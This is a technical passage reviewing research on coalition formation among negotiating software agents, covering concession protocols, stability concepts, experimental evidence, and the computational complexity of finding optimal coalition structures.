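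The original definitions concern uncertain abilities, but the idea also applies to private costs. Suppose A and D each earn 27.50 from the flood map and B earns 5. A, C and D could together earn only 54, less than the 55 A and D already earn. But if A estimates C's cost at 30 instead of 36, it thinks the three could earn 60. It might then propose payments of 69 for itself, 49 for D and 32 for C, believing that all three would gain. Because A believes this, the existing agreement is not in the strong Bayesian core. It is in the weak Bayesian core, because C would reject a payment of 32, which doesn't cover its cost, and no other division of the 150 would make all three better off.

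In *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, Ieong and Shoham distinguish three versions of the core according to how much the agents know: before they receive any private information, after they learn their own, and after everything is known. If agents are risk-neutral, checking whether a stable agreement exists in any of the three cases means checking whether a set of linear constraints can be satisfied.

In the experiments by Kraus and colleagues, the split that produced the most stable coalitions was not a stable negotiating strategy. Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007) connect the two kinds of stability in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*. They prove that if the Bayesian core of a game and of each of its subgames is non-empty, the corresponding bargaining game has an equilibrium that leads to an agreement in the Bayesian core. Conversely, a bargaining equilibrium with certain properties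 leads to an agreement in that core. The experiments don't contradict this, because the kernel is a different concept from the Bayesian core and the agents followed fixed rules instead of playing an equilibrium of the whole bargaining game.

A formal analysis of the whole game would be difficult. In *Coalitional Bargaining with Agent Type Uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier model negotiations in which delay reduces the payoff, as in the auction with falling prices. They describe the equilibria as solutions to a system of polynomial conditions but approximate them with a heuristic. In their later work on repeated coalition formation, they call finding such an equilibrium "practically infeasible" because there are so many possible beliefs and strategies.

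In the same paper they criticise the approach of Kraus and colleagues for maximising social welfare instead of individual rationality and for leaving out learning. The first criticism is only partly fair. Kraus and colleagues reported total profits, but they also tested whether individual agents would gain by changing their strategy. They give no guarantee for strategies they did not test.

### How researchers could test the claim now

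The method that Kraus and colleagues used is an early form of what researchers now call empirical game-theoretic analysis. It uses simulations to estimate what agents earn with different combinations of strategies and then analyses the results as a game. Wellman and colleagues measure stability by regret, the most that an agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs:

regret = (best profit from any alternative strategy) − (profit from the current strategy).

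Regret is the most any agent can gain by switching strategies, so it is zero in an exact equilibrium. Reporting the regret for α = 0.8, with a margin of error, would be more informative than reporting that deviation "was not beneficial", because readers could see how large a gain the tests might have missed.

Researchers can test whether 0.8 is an equilibrium among the eleven values of α marked on the 2004 graph by simulating only eleven populations. They need one in which every agent uses 0.8, and one for each of the other ten values, in which a single agent uses that value and the rest use 0.8. Simulating every possible combination for 16 agents would require more than 5.3 million populations.

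Researchers can also approximate this larger game with a smaller one. One method, deviation-preserving reduction, calculates each player's payoff by treating that player as one agent and each of the other players as several. When four players stand in for 16 agents, each of the other three represents five agents, and the number of populations to simulate drops to 3,146. Wellman and colleagues cite a study that reduced financial markets with up to 216 agents to games of four or six players.

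To reduce noise, they recommend correcting for factors that make some runs more profitable than others. In coalition formation, these could include an agent's skills and the prices of the tasks it can help with. For example, a lone agent that happens to have rare skills will earn more regardless of its compromise factor.

Adding strategies can raise the measured regret but never lower it, apart from sampling error, so a result based on eleven values of α is a lower bound on the regret. The strategy that accepts at 0.8 but proposes at 1 should be among the first additions. A more systematic approach is to train an agent to find the best reply, as *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for the strategy combinations it evaluates.

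*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery* adds the trained strategies to the simulated game, estimates every payoff again from 1,000 simulations, and then calculates the regret. The same method could test compromise by training an agent against a population that uses α = 0.8. The agent could learn to demand more in some rounds or from some partners. If it still gained nothing, this would be much stronger evidence that self-interested agents keep to the compromise than a comparison with a few fixed values of α, although training might fail to find the best reply.

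Researchers can't simply list the possible values of α for agents built on language models, because these agents don't follow an explicit formula. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* directly studies how stable such agents' coalitions are, in 2,400 episodes with three model architectures. A prompting method called Coalition-of-Thought significantly improved stability.

When agents negotiate over several rounds, they can learn from each other's refusals, so an agent that plans to compromise at the start may have reason to change its strategy later. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each agent's strategy must be the best one at every decision point, given what the agent believes by then. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) applies this stricter standard to games that researchers estimate from simulations. Researchers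 could use such a method to check whether B should keep to α = 0.8 both before the first round and after A has turned B down.

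## Reaching agreement by gradual concessions

In the mechanism that Aknine and Shehory published in 2005, each agent starts with the coalition structure it likes best and moves down its ranking, which can include ties, until the agents agree. How much each agent gives up therefore depends on how far apart their preferences are, rather than on a compromise factor that someone chooses.

### Preferences without prices

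Aknine and Shehory built the mechanism for a European project to detect racist and revisionist web content in several languages. The project's linguists had found several thousand criteria, such as expressions that only racists use, ordinary words like "their" that are unusually frequent in racist texts, and certain word pairs and suffixes. No single criterion is conclusive. Each agent applies one, and a coalition of agents analyses a document. Applying every criterion to every document would take too long, so the agents negotiate over which documents to analyse and in what order. An agent makes a concession by accepting a different document or a later turn.

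Caillou, Aknine and Pinson (2002), in *A Multi-Agent Method for Forming and Dynamic Restructuring of Pareto Optimal Coalitions*, had already faced the same difficulty with university timetables. Agents for professors and for groups of students form a coalition for every class. One professor may like mornings and another may refuse to teach on Mondays, and there is no common scale for such wishes. A timetable that a professor rates 8 and a student group rates 6 isn't necessarily better than one they rate 4 and 7, because a point may not mean the same thing to both.

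Caillou and colleagues therefore looked for a Pareto-optimal timetable, one that nobody can improve for one agent without making another worse off, rather than the timetable with the highest total. Their agents negotiate in a fixed order. The first agent sends its favourite timetables, then its second favourites, and so on down to those that are no better for it than the present situation. Each later agent removes the timetables it finds unacceptable, sorts the rest by its own preferences and passes them on. The last agent chooses its favourite from the first batch that contains anything acceptable.

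The result is Pareto-optimal because of the order in which the timetables arrive. The first agent has already sent every timetable it would prefer, and some agent has refused each one. The same holds for the second agent among the timetables that the first likes equally, and so on down the chain. Aknine and Caillou (2004) presented the method again two years later in *Agreements Without Disagreements*. The 2005 mechanism keeps the basic idea, drops the fixed order, and adds a way of using relationships between tasks.

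### Grouping related tasks

Two documents on the same website often use similar language, so word frequencies calculated for one may be useful for the other. If one coalition handles both, it can reuse the work. Aknine and Shehory distinguish six relationships of this sort.

| Relationship | What it means for two tasks |
|---|---|
| Total covering | The agents chosen for either task can also do the other, and the tasks don't conflict |
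| Inclusive covering | Some of the agents chosen for one task can do the other |
| Partial covering | Some of the agents chosen for each task can do the other |
| Total complementarity | Each task can reuse the other's results |
| Dependence | Only one of the tasks needs the other's results |
| Competition | Both tasks compute the same indicator by different methods |

Two competing tasks should not appear in the same solution, so an agent can skip every solution that contains both. It can use the other relationships to help decide which tasks to combine and give to a single coalition. In Aknine and Shehory's example, an agent with four tasks has to examine four coalitions, but only two if it combines the tasks into two pairs.

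The effect on whole coalition structures can be much larger. Four agents can form 15 coalitions. If each can take on any number of tasks, there are 15⁴ = 50,625 ways to assign four separate tasks but only 15² = 225 ways to assign two pairs. But the agent has to know which pairs to form. Four tasks can be grouped in 15 ways, and an agent that tried them all would face 72,465 assignments, more than if it kept the tasks separate. The relationships reduce the search only if they rule out most of the groupings.

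None of this requires any agent to accept less, but Aknine and Shehory expect it to make agents more accommodating. If A is going to do a task that matters to B, and will need B's help later, both have a reason to be flexible. They also argue that agents that overlook a dependency only postpone the conflict, and may have to break up coalitions they have already formed and negotiate again.

### The tree of task combinations

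An agent next has to work out which of its preferred combinations fit together. In an example with eight tasks, T1 to T8, agent C1 likes seven combinations. It sorts them into three lists according to a task they share, with its favourites first:

- {T1, T2, T3} and {T1, T2}
- {T4, T5}, {T5, T6} and {T3, T4, T5}
- {T6, T7} and {T6, T7, T8}

C1 puts its favourite combination, {T1, T2, T3}, at the root of a binary tree. One branch covers the solutions that include this combination, and the other covers those that don't. On the "include" branch, C1 can ignore the rest of the first list, because those combinations also contain T1, so it goes on to {T4, T5} and then to {T6, T7}. On the "exclude" branch, it tries {T1, T2} instead. Each path through the tree yields a "support", the set of task combinations that a solution's coalitions would carry out. If C1 includes {T1, T2, T3}, excludes {T4, T5}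 and includes {T5, T6}, it can complete the support by adding T4 and T7 as single tasks. It adds single tasks only at the end so they don't make the tree deeper.

There are 128 ways to include or exclude seven combinations, but in this example only 27 avoid doing a task twice (counting the one that includes nothing). The agent uses the tree to find these, starting with those it is likely to prefer. C1 then decides which agents should carry out each combination, so one support yields several coalition structures.

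### The rules of the negotiation

Any agent can start a negotiation, for example when a search engine delivers new documents. The agent that starts it asks the others to list their tasks in order of priority. These lists can include alternatives and conditions. For example, an agent may want to analyse any one of three documents first, and a fourth document second if another agent provides the resources. Once the agents have exchanged lists, each can compute its own tree and coalition structures.

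Each agent compares these structures with the reference state, the outcome it keeps if the negotiation fails. If the agents have already formed coalitions, the reference state is the current arrangement. It has to be feasible and the same for every agent, because otherwise the agents might reach solutions that contradict each other. Each agent rejects any structure it considers worse than the reference state and sorts the rest into groups of structures it likes equally.

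The agent that started the negotiation signs its favourite group and sends it to another agent of its choice. The recipient discards any structures that are worse for it than the reference state and sorts the rest into its own groups. If a structure is at least as good as the recipient's own first choice, the recipient signs it and forwards it to the next agent. If a structure is acceptable but not that good, the recipient can concede by signing and forwarding it anyway, or, if enough time remains, hold it back for now and send out its own favourites.

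Before an agent moves down to its next group, it may wait for a reply or a counterproposal, so concessions tend to alternate. When an agent receives structures that all the others have signed, it can choose one from the group it likes best and announce it as the solution. The others have to accept because their signatures commit them. If time remains and the agent has groups it hasn't yet proposed, it can keep negotiating instead.

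Agents announce which structures they find unacceptable, and nobody may propose those again. An agent can also reject a task combination, which the others then remove from their trees. This can save a good deal of work: if another agent rejected {T4, T5} in the example above, C1 would lose 9 of its 27 possible supports at once.

The reference state can also shorten later negotiations. When the university adds a class in the timetable system, the agents adjust the current timetable for the change and look for one at least as good. Few timetables pass this test, so the agents forward fewer of them. Caillou and colleagues increased the number of classes from four to eight in a system with four agents. The number of possible timetables grew from 83,521 to about 7 billion, while the scale of their graph of average message size ends at 1,400 timetables. The timetable the agents agree on is still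 Pareto-optimal, but it will probably differ from the one they would have chosen starting afresh.

### Two agents and seven structures

Aknine and Shehory illustrate the negotiation with two agents, C1 and C2, and seven coalition structures, E0 (the reference state) to E6. They took the example from the 2002 paper, which also gives numerical utilities that the agents use only to rank the structures.

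| Structure | Utility for C1 | Utility for C2 | C1's ranking | C2's ranking | Sent by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E6 | 10 | −1 | 1st | Unacceptable | C1 |
| E3 | 4 | 8 | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd | C1 |
| E4 | 4 | 5 | Joint 2nd | 3rd | C1 |
| E2 | 2 | 8 | 3rd | Joint 2nd | Nobody |
| E1 | 0 | 10 | Joint last | 1st | C2 |
| E5 | −2 | 2 | Unacceptable | 4th | Nobody |
| E0 | 0 | 0 | Joint last | Last | Nobody |

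C1 opens with E6. C2 refuses because E6 would leave it worse off than the reference state, and proposes its own favourite, E1. C1 values E1 the same as no agreement, so it doesn't reject E1, but it still has better structures to suggest. It therefore concedes by sending its second group, E3 and E4. C2 prefers E3, which it values as much as its own second choice. If C2 signs E3, the negotiation ends.

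The agents never have to discuss E2 or E5, but they did have to evaluate them, because each agent ranked all seven structures before the first message. In this example, the early agreement saves communication but no computation. It could also save computation if agents worked out each group only when they needed it. Caillou and colleagues used a heuristic of this kind, in which agents search only for the best group and set aside a partly built timetable as soon as they can tell that it won't belong to that group.

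These two agents might never have agreed if the compromise level had been fixed. E3 gives C1 only 40% of its best outcome, while C2 gets 80% of its own. If each had required at least 80%, C1 would have accepted only E6, the one structure here that C2 is certain to refuse because it leaves C2 worse off than before.

The example also shows why Aknine and Shehory dropped the fixed order. Under the 2002 rules, if C1 goes first, the agents reach E3 after C1 has sent three structures. But if C2 goes first, it sends E1, and C1, as the last agent, accepts because E1 is no worse than the reference state. The negotiation ends after one structure, with 10 for C2 and nothing for C1. The 2005 rules let C1 put E1 aside and reply with a counterproposal. This reduces the advantage of going first, but the agents have to exchange more structures.

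Suppose C2 hesitates and C1 makes another concession by sending E2. C2 likes E2 exactly as much as E3, but the protocol has it keep the two in separate groups because C1, which offered E3 first, prefers E3. If C2 uses this information to break the tie, it chooses E3, which is equally good for C2 and better for C1. If C2 merged the groups and picked at random, the agents could end up with E2, which isn't Pareto-optimal.

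### When neither agent gives way

Instead of signing E3, C2 can wait to see whether C1 accepts E1. The rules therefore don't guarantee that the negotiation ends on E1 or E3 before time runs out, although Aknine and Shehory write that it "inevitably" does. If C1 insists on E3 and C2 on E1 until the deadline has passed, both are left with E0, although both prefer E3. If each gives way at the last moment and signs the other's proposal, both agents have signed both E1 and E3, and no rule determines which one counts.

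C1 loses nothing if it refuses to move and the negotiation fails, because E1 is worth no more to it than E0, whereas C2 would lose 8. If C2 knew this, it would do best to sign E3 immediately, but C1's preferences are private. C2 can see only that C1 has neither signed E1 nor refused it. Waiting for a small further concession won't help C2, because C1's next step down is E2, which is no better for C2 than E3. C2 gains by waiting only if C1 concedes all the way to its last group.

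Aknine and Shehory argue that one of the agents will normally yield, relying on the finding of Kraus and colleagues that compromise can benefit a self-interested agent. But that finding comes from auctions in which prices fell every round and other coalitions could take the task. The 2005 protocol has a deadline but no falling price, so an agreement reached early is worth no more to the agents than the same agreement reached just before the deadline. A self-interested agent therefore has little reason to concede early. The designer must choose a deadline instead of a compromise factor, and perhaps also how long agents hold back structures they could accept. These choices may affect the number of messages as much as the factor did.

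More recent work has tried to settle who should concede. Guéneron and Bonnet (2024), in *Un protocole de concessions monotones pour la formation distribuée de coalitions*, adapted a general negotiation protocol by Ulle Endriss to coalition formation. Each agent proposes a coalition structure, and in every round the agent with the least to lose has to make a new proposal. In its basic form, the rule calculates for each agent

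(utility of its own proposal − utility of the worst proposal on the table) / (utility of its own proposal),

where all the utilities are the agent's own. The agent with the lowest value concedes.

When C1 and C2 follow the rule, they take the same path that Aknine and Shehory describe, but without the standoff. C1 proposes E6 and C2 proposes E1. C1's value is (10 − 0)/10 = 1 and C2's is (10 + 1)/10 = 1.1, so C1 has to concede. It moves to E3. C1's value is then (4 − 0)/4 = 1 and C2's is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2, so C2 has to concede, and the agents agree on E3.

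The rule needs more information than the 2005 mechanism does. A ranking isn't enough to calculate these ratios, and every agent has to know the others' utilities to check whose turn it is. Guéneron and Bonnet acknowledge that their protocol doesn't keep information private, but they can show that it always terminates, because agents blacklist the proposals they have abandoned and the number of structures is finite.

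They also compare several definitions of a concession. An "egocentric" concession only requires the conceding agent to accept less for itself, while a "strong" one requires it to make every other agent better off. C1's step from E3 to E2 would be egocentric but not strong, because C1 gives up 2 and C2 gains nothing. In their simulations, rules that took the whole coalition's gains into account worked well when combined with the strong definition or with either of two more that also protect the other agents.

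One of their theorems shows that gradual concessions lead to the equal split that Kraus and colleagues used. The members of a coalition negotiate over its surplus, the amount by which its value exceeds what they could earn separately. Each starts by demanding as much as possible, and the agent whose proposal has the lowest product of all the members' gains has to concede. For a fixed sum, this product is highest when all the shares are equal, so the concessions end in an equal split. For the flood map, this again gives A, B and D 20 each. The agents can therefore skip the negotiation and divide the surplus equally from the start.

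Even when a protocol settles who concedes, its running time still rises with the number of agents. Guéneron and Bonnet's protocol took about 0.19 seconds per game with 8 agents and about 8 seconds with 10, a roughly 42-fold increase, while the number of partitions grows only 28-fold. It was still far faster than computing the optimal solutions, which took tens of minutes with 8 agents and hours with 10.

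### What the experiments counted

Aknine and Shehory tested their mechanism with 2 to 10 agents and averaged 10 runs for each point on their graphs. They counted the coalition structures that the agents sent and evaluated, and compared this count with the number expected if agents ignored the relationships between tasks.

| | 4 agents, 4 documents | 10 agents, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Structures sent | 18 | 5,058 |
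| Structures evaluated | Shown only in a graph | 8,983 |
| Expected without task relationships | 6,561 | 45,927 |

With 10 agents, the mechanism evaluated about a fifth of the expected number of structures and sent about a ninth. Aknine and Shehory conclude that compromise significantly reduces computation and communication, and that using task relationships reduces them further. Their 2006 conference version, *A Feasible and Practical Coalition Formation Mechanism Leveraging Compromise and Task Relationships*, makes the same claims.

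These figures don't support the claim about compromise, because the agents made concessions in all the reported experiments. Measuring what compromise saves would have required varying how readily the agents conceded while keeping the tasks and their relationships the same.

It isn't obvious what such a test would show. If C1 and C2 never conceded, they would send only one structure each but form no coalition. If C1 signed anything acceptable straight away, the agents would also need only two structures in total, and they would settle on E1, from which C1 gains nothing. If C1 holds out for a while, the agents need four structures, and C1 gets 4 instead of 0. Compromise therefore reduces communication in this example but leaves C1 worse off. A useful test would have to report how often the agents agreed and what each of them got, along with the number of messages.

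The comparison is weak evidence even about task relationships. The researchers calculated the figure of 45,927 separately rather than obtaining it from agents that negotiated without using the relationships. It appears to count all the structures that such agents might have to consider. The agents would probably agree before considering them all, so part of the apparent saving comes from stopping early.

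The baseline is hard to make sense of in any case, and Aknine and Shehory don't explain how they calculated it. The figure for four agents, 6,561, equals 9⁴, as if there were nine options for each of the four tasks. The same formula would give about 3.5 billion for ten tasks, but the published figure is exactly seven times 6,561. Even if each task went to a single agent, the number of possible assignments would grow from 4⁴ = 256 in the smaller setting to 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, in the larger one. The baseline in the 2002 paper does grow at this kind of rate, from 83,521 timetables for four classes (17⁴) to 7 billion for eight (close to 17⁸).

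The error, if it is one, may understate the mechanism's advantage. If agents without task relationships faced billions of structures, evaluating only 8,983 would be a far greater reduction than the paper claims. Taken at face value, though, the figures show an advantage that shrinks quickly as agents are added. The baseline is 365 times the number of structures sent with 4 agents, but only 9 times with 10.

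One experiment compared agents that used task relationships with agents that didn't, on the same tasks. The gains were about 13% higher with the relationships. Aknine and Shehory call this a gain in computation but don't define the unit. If it does refer to computation, it is much smaller than the reduction of about 80% implied by 8,983 and 45,927, so most of that reduction would have to come from something other than the relationships. Concessions, early stopping and the baseline itself could each explain part of it.

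The mechanism's overhead also rises steeply, as Aknine and Shehory point out. Between 4 and 10 agents, the number of structures sent grew 281-fold, or by a factor of about 2.6 each time an agent and a document were added. At that rate, 20 agents with 20 documents would send about 60 million. Aknine and Shehory mention further experiments with more than 50 agents but give no counts. If growth was similarly fast in those experiments, the agents must have had far fewer documents each, or preferences that were easier to reconcile. The number of messages varied considerably with how much the agents' preferences conflicted. With only 10 runs per point and no measure of the spread, the averages could be quite imprecise.

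### What agents have to reveal

The mechanism assumes that agents send honest lists of the tasks they want. Aknine and Shehory state this assumption explicitly, describing agents as cooperative in this respect but self-interested in others. The mechanism also assumes that agents keep their commitments.

They are more cautious about the announcements of unacceptable structures, which they expect only from agents that trust each other. Such an announcement saves others from working on proposals that are bound to fail, but they can also infer from it what the agent might accept. Agents without trust would keep this information to themselves and so receive more proposals they would reject.

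Agents could also abuse the announcements. C2 could falsely declare E2, E3 and E4 unacceptable, which would bar everyone from proposing them. That would leave E1 as the only agreement both C1 and C2 could accept, and it gives C2 10 instead of the 8 it would get from E3. C1 has nothing to lose by signing, so the trick might well work. But C1 could similarly declare E1 unacceptable, and if both agents did this, they would rule out every possible agreement.

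In the document-filtering system, these assumptions are reasonable because one project runs all the agents and can program them to be honest. It could also give them a common goal, which would make concessions unnecessary. *Decentralized Coalition Structure Formation for Interdependent Tasks Allocation* (Ahmadoun, Bonzon and colleagues, including Shehory, 2021) takes this approach. Its agents pass a token around. In the first round they look for any coalition structure that meets all the requirements, and in later rounds each agent checks whether changing tasks, or replacing or swapping with another agent, would raise a shared score. In a small example with four robots and two tasks, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.75 when two robots trade places. The robots have no preferences of their own, so neither has to be persuaded. With up to 100 agents and 20 tasks, the results were close to optimal.

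Firms competing for a flood-map contract can't use this method because they have no shared score to improve. They need a concession protocol instead, but they also have the strongest reasons to send misleading lists.

Even honest agents that keep their utilities private reveal a lot about their preferences as they negotiate. Since agents propose their favourites first, C2 knows C1's three favourite structures once C1 has sent its second group. A rival could exploit this information, but it can also help the agents agree sooner.

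### Inferring what the others want

*Reaching agreements for coalition formation through derivation of agents' intentions* (2006) uses this information to reduce the effort of forming coalitions, particularly when agents form them repeatedly. It keeps the task relationships and adds a graph that agents use to derive each other's intentions from the proposals they have received. An agent that knows the others' intentions can look for structures that suit them as well as itself, so the agents may reach a consensus earlier. The mechanism also offers several strategies for passing proposals on and can reorganise existing coalitions.

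Génin and Aknine (2008), in *Coalition Formation Strategies for Self-Interested Agents*, also had agents use what they had learned from others to make better proposals. Arib and Aknine (2012), in *Enhancing Coalition Formation in Multi-Agent Systems When Agents Plan Their Activities*, give a simple formula for doing this. To estimate how much another agent wants an action *b*, an agent calculates

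Δ(b) = Σ fₖ(b)/k,

where fₖ(*b*) is the number of times *b* appears in the *k*th group of structures that the other agent has sent. An action that appears twice in the first group and once in the third scores 2 + 1/3. Early and frequent mentions count most. The agent then adds the combinations that the other seems to want to its own lists, provided that it is interested in them too.

The paper's worked example doesn't quite follow the formula. An agent receives four structures. All four contain the action b₂ and only two contain b₁, so b₂ must score higher however the structures are grouped, but the printed ranking puts b₁ first.

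Arib and Aknine's agents also plan ahead. In a carpooling example, they consider later legs of a journey as well as the next one. Each agent gives its actions a "desirability" score, which is higher for actions that few agents can perform and for those that make other valuable actions possible. The score falls exponentially with time, so an action that starts one time unit later counts for about 37% as much. Agents can derive each other's preferences this way only if they can see each other's plans, which is a stronger assumption than honest task lists.

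In simulations with 10 to 100 agents, agents that chose what to send based on desirability sent and evaluated fewer proposals than agents that chose with a fixed probability (each result was averaged over 50 runs). In a separate test with 20 agents, the two strategies generally earned agents a similar share of the possible gain over their reference state.

This is better evidence of a saving than the 2005 counts, because the researchers ran both strategies instead of calculating a baseline. However, the saving came from a better choice of proposals. Both groups of agents had the same minimum, accepting anything at least as good as the reference state. Sklab and colleagues later found a similar effect in OCFA, where paying more attention to others' proposals shortened a negotiation about as much as accepting higher costs did. If C1 could have guessed from the start that C2 would refuse E6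 and sign E3, it could have opened with E3, saving both agents two steps and reaching the same coalition.

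## What compromise does and does not change in worst-case complexity

The savings measured so far come from particular simulations. Worst-case complexity describes how much computation or communication the hardest possible input requires, and how fast that amount grows with the number of agents. It depends on whether the agents have to find the partition with the highest total value, a partition in which no agent wants to leave its coalition, or a coalition that all its members accept.

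### Why a rough guarantee needs an exponential search

A designer who stops a search early usually wants a limit on how bad the result can be. In 1999 Sandholm and colleagues proved how much searching is needed to guarantee such a limit. They assume that every coalition has a value of at least zero and that the values follow no known pattern. An algorithm examines some of the partitions of the agents into coalitions and returns the best one it has seen, with a guarantee that the optimal value is at most a stated multiple of the value found.

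To give any such guarantee, the algorithm must see every coalition at least once as part of some partition. A coalition it has missed could be worth a million times more than all the others together. Now take any one agent, A. With *n* agents, A can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions, one for each subset of the other agents. A partition puts A in exactly one coalition, so it reveals only one of these. The algorithm therefore needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, which is 512 for 10 agents and about 537 million for 30. (Sandholm and colleagues reach the same number by a longer count.)

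With *n* agents, an algorithm can guarantee at least 1/*n* of the optimal value by examining 2^(*n*−1) partitions: the one that keeps all the agents together and every one that divides them into two groups. Together, these contain every coalition. If the most valuable coalition is worth M, the best partition examined is worth at least M, because no coalition has a negative value. The optimum has at most *n* coalitions, each worth at most M, so it is worth at most *n* times as much as the best partition examined. With three or more agents, the gap can be that large. If each agent is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth nothing, the optimum is worth *n* and the best partition examined is worth 1.

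Accepting a weaker guarantee doesn't reduce this minimum, because the argument about A applies to any factor. For 10 agents, guaranteeing that the optimum is at most a thousand times better than the best partition found requires examining the same 512 partitions as guaranteeing that it is at most ten times better.

When some coalition values are negative, Sandholm and colleagues suggest adding a constant to each. This can change which partition is best, because a partition with more coalitions receives the constant more often. Suppose two agents lose 1 each if they work alone and 1.5 in total if they work together. They should work together, but adding 1.5 to each coalition's value makes working alone look better, because its total becomes 1 while the total for working together becomes 0. Adding a constant for each member of a coalition avoids the problem, since every partition then gains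 the same amount.

Once the algorithm has examined the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, the guarantee improves quickly. Examining one more, the partition in which every agent is alone, halves the factor from *n* to *n*/2. The algorithm then moves from partitions with many small coalitions towards those with fewer, larger ones. The table applies the formula of Sandholm and colleagues to 10 agents.

| Partitions examined | Share of all partitions | Optimum is at most |
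|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.44% | 10 times better |
| 513 | 0.44% | 5 times better |
| 1,308 | 1.1% | 3 times better |
| 30,015 | 26% | 2 times better |
| 115,975 | 100% | No better |

Accepting a factor of 3 instead of 2 reduces the search in this later phase by about 96%. But the first phase soon becomes too long as the number of agents grows. For 24 agents, guaranteeing a factor of 12 requires searching 8,388,609 partitions, and *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) points out that the optimum could still be 12 times better than the solution found.

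The agents can share the search, and Sandholm and colleagues suggest assigning the portions at random so that each agent's expected workload is the same. Thirty agents would still have to examine about 18 million partitions each.

### Doubling instead of tripling

If an algorithm can look up the value of each coalition directly, it can use dynamic programming to find the exact optimum for *n* agents in a number of steps proportional to 3ⁿ, without going through partitions one by one. *Approximate Coalition Structure Generation* (Service and Adams, 2010) presents an algorithm that guarantees at least an eighth of the optimum in time proportional to 2ⁿ. The best earlier guarantee for that amount of time was 2/*n* of the optimum, or a fifteenth for 30 agents.

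For 30 agents, 3ⁿ is about 206 trillion and 2ⁿ about 1.07 billion. Ignoring constant factors, accepting a guarantee of an eighth of the optimum therefore cuts the work by a factor of about 190,000. But each additional agent still doubles the work, compared with tripling it in an exact search. Accepting less than an eighth wouldn't change this, because any guarantee at all takes time at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

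Much of this time goes into reading the values of 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. Agents could shorten the input by listing only the coalitions that have nonzero value. Sandholm and colleagues prove that finding the best partition from such a list is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

Compromise hardly helps with such a list either. Just picking the most valuable coalition on a list of *z* coalitions guarantees a factor of *z*. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor of z^0.99.

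### Assumptions that make the problem easier

In *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, Shehory and Kraus (1998) considered agents that must assign a group to each task, and limited the size of the groups. With 30 agents and a cap of four members per group, 31,930 coalitions remain out of more than a billion. Their algorithms have a ratio bound, which limits how far the result can fall short of the best one possible under the cap.

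A simple greedy rule gives a bound like this. The agents form the most valuable coalition available, remove its members, and repeat until nobody is left. Each coalition they form has at most four members, and each member belongs to only one coalition in the best capped partition, so forming it breaks up at most four of those coalitions. None of these can be worth more than the new one, or the agents would have formed it first. The greedy result is therefore worth at least a quarter as much as the best capped partition.

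Here compromise does change the worst case, because finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with a cap of three members, whereas the greedy rule takes polynomial time. But the agents need the cap as well as the compromise, and the cap may exclude a valuable coalition. Sandholm and colleagues note that ignoring even one coalition can leave the result arbitrarily far from the optimum. In the request-for-proposals setting, a cap equal to the number of subtasks does not reduce the value of the result, because any extra members would be idle.

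The problem also shrinks if many agents are interchangeable. When 30 agents come in three types with ten of each, only the number of each type in a coalition matters, which leaves 1,330 kinds of coalition.

Other results assume that coalition values follow a random pattern. In *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, Majumdar (2025) assumes that there are a few non-overlapping groups of agents, called templates, and that a coalition is worth the sum of the weights of the templates it fully contains, plus random noise. Majumdar argues that greedy methods then get close to the optimum in polynomial time with high probability, while dynamic programming and branch-and-bound need exponential time.

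This result is weaker than it sounds because the greedy methods start from a list of candidates that already includes the templates, so they don't have to find the templates among 2ⁿ coalitions. They don't even need the list, because the coalition of all agents contains every template. Apart from the noise, that coalition is worth as much as the best partition, and any algorithm could evaluate it first.

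The proof also has a gap. It puts the chance of unusually large noise in any one coalition at no more than 1/(4*n*²), but it requires the noise to be small in all of up to *n* · 2ⁿ coalitions. For 30 agents, these chances add up to about 9 million, which is no use as an upper limit on a probability. Limiting the argument to a short list of candidates would help bound the noise in those candidates, but the true optimum still depends on the noise in all the other coalitions.

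### How far current algorithms get

The fastest exact algorithms still take time proportional to 3ⁿ for n agents in the worst case, but they avoid a lot of unnecessary work. For example, dynamic programming can cover every partition of four agents by splitting only coalitions of sizes 4 and 2. It can skip those of size 3 because it can reach a partition such as one pair and two single agents by splitting the four into two pairs and then splitting one pair.

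*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses these sizes in advance for each number of agents. For 10 agents, one process splits coalitions of sizes 2, 4, 6 and 10 while another splits those of sizes 2, 8 and 10, and together they cover the whole search space. The SMART algorithm combines this method with two others that can finish sooner on easier data. SEFAR (Taguelmimt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea and can divide the sizes among more processes. The table compares worst-case times in seconds with those of two older dynamic-programming algorithms, IDP and ODP.

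| Agents | IDP | ODP | SMART (dynamic-programming part) | SEFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 887 | 675 | 427 | Not reported |
| 27 | 7,078 | 5,508 | 3,390 | Not reported |

The 2026 paper doesn't compare SEFAR with SMART directly. But both papers give the same times for IDP and ODP with 20 to 22 agents, so the columns are probably comparable.

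Between 20 and 27 agents, the time for SMART's dynamic-programming part grows by a factor of 2.96 per agent, almost exactly the factor of 3 expected from 3ⁿ growth. At that rate, 30 agents would take about a day and 40 agents about 170 years. SMART takes roughly half as long as IDP, but adding one agent more than cancels that saving.

For larger groups, researchers give up the guarantee. Taguelmimt and colleagues published SALDAE in 2025. It handles hundreds or thousands of agents, while they report that the fastest exact method they tested it against is limited to 30 to 40. SALDAE starts from several partitions and repeatedly splits or merges coalitions, continuing from the most valuable partition on its list. Whenever it finds a new best partition, it also examines partitions on a path between the old best and the new one.

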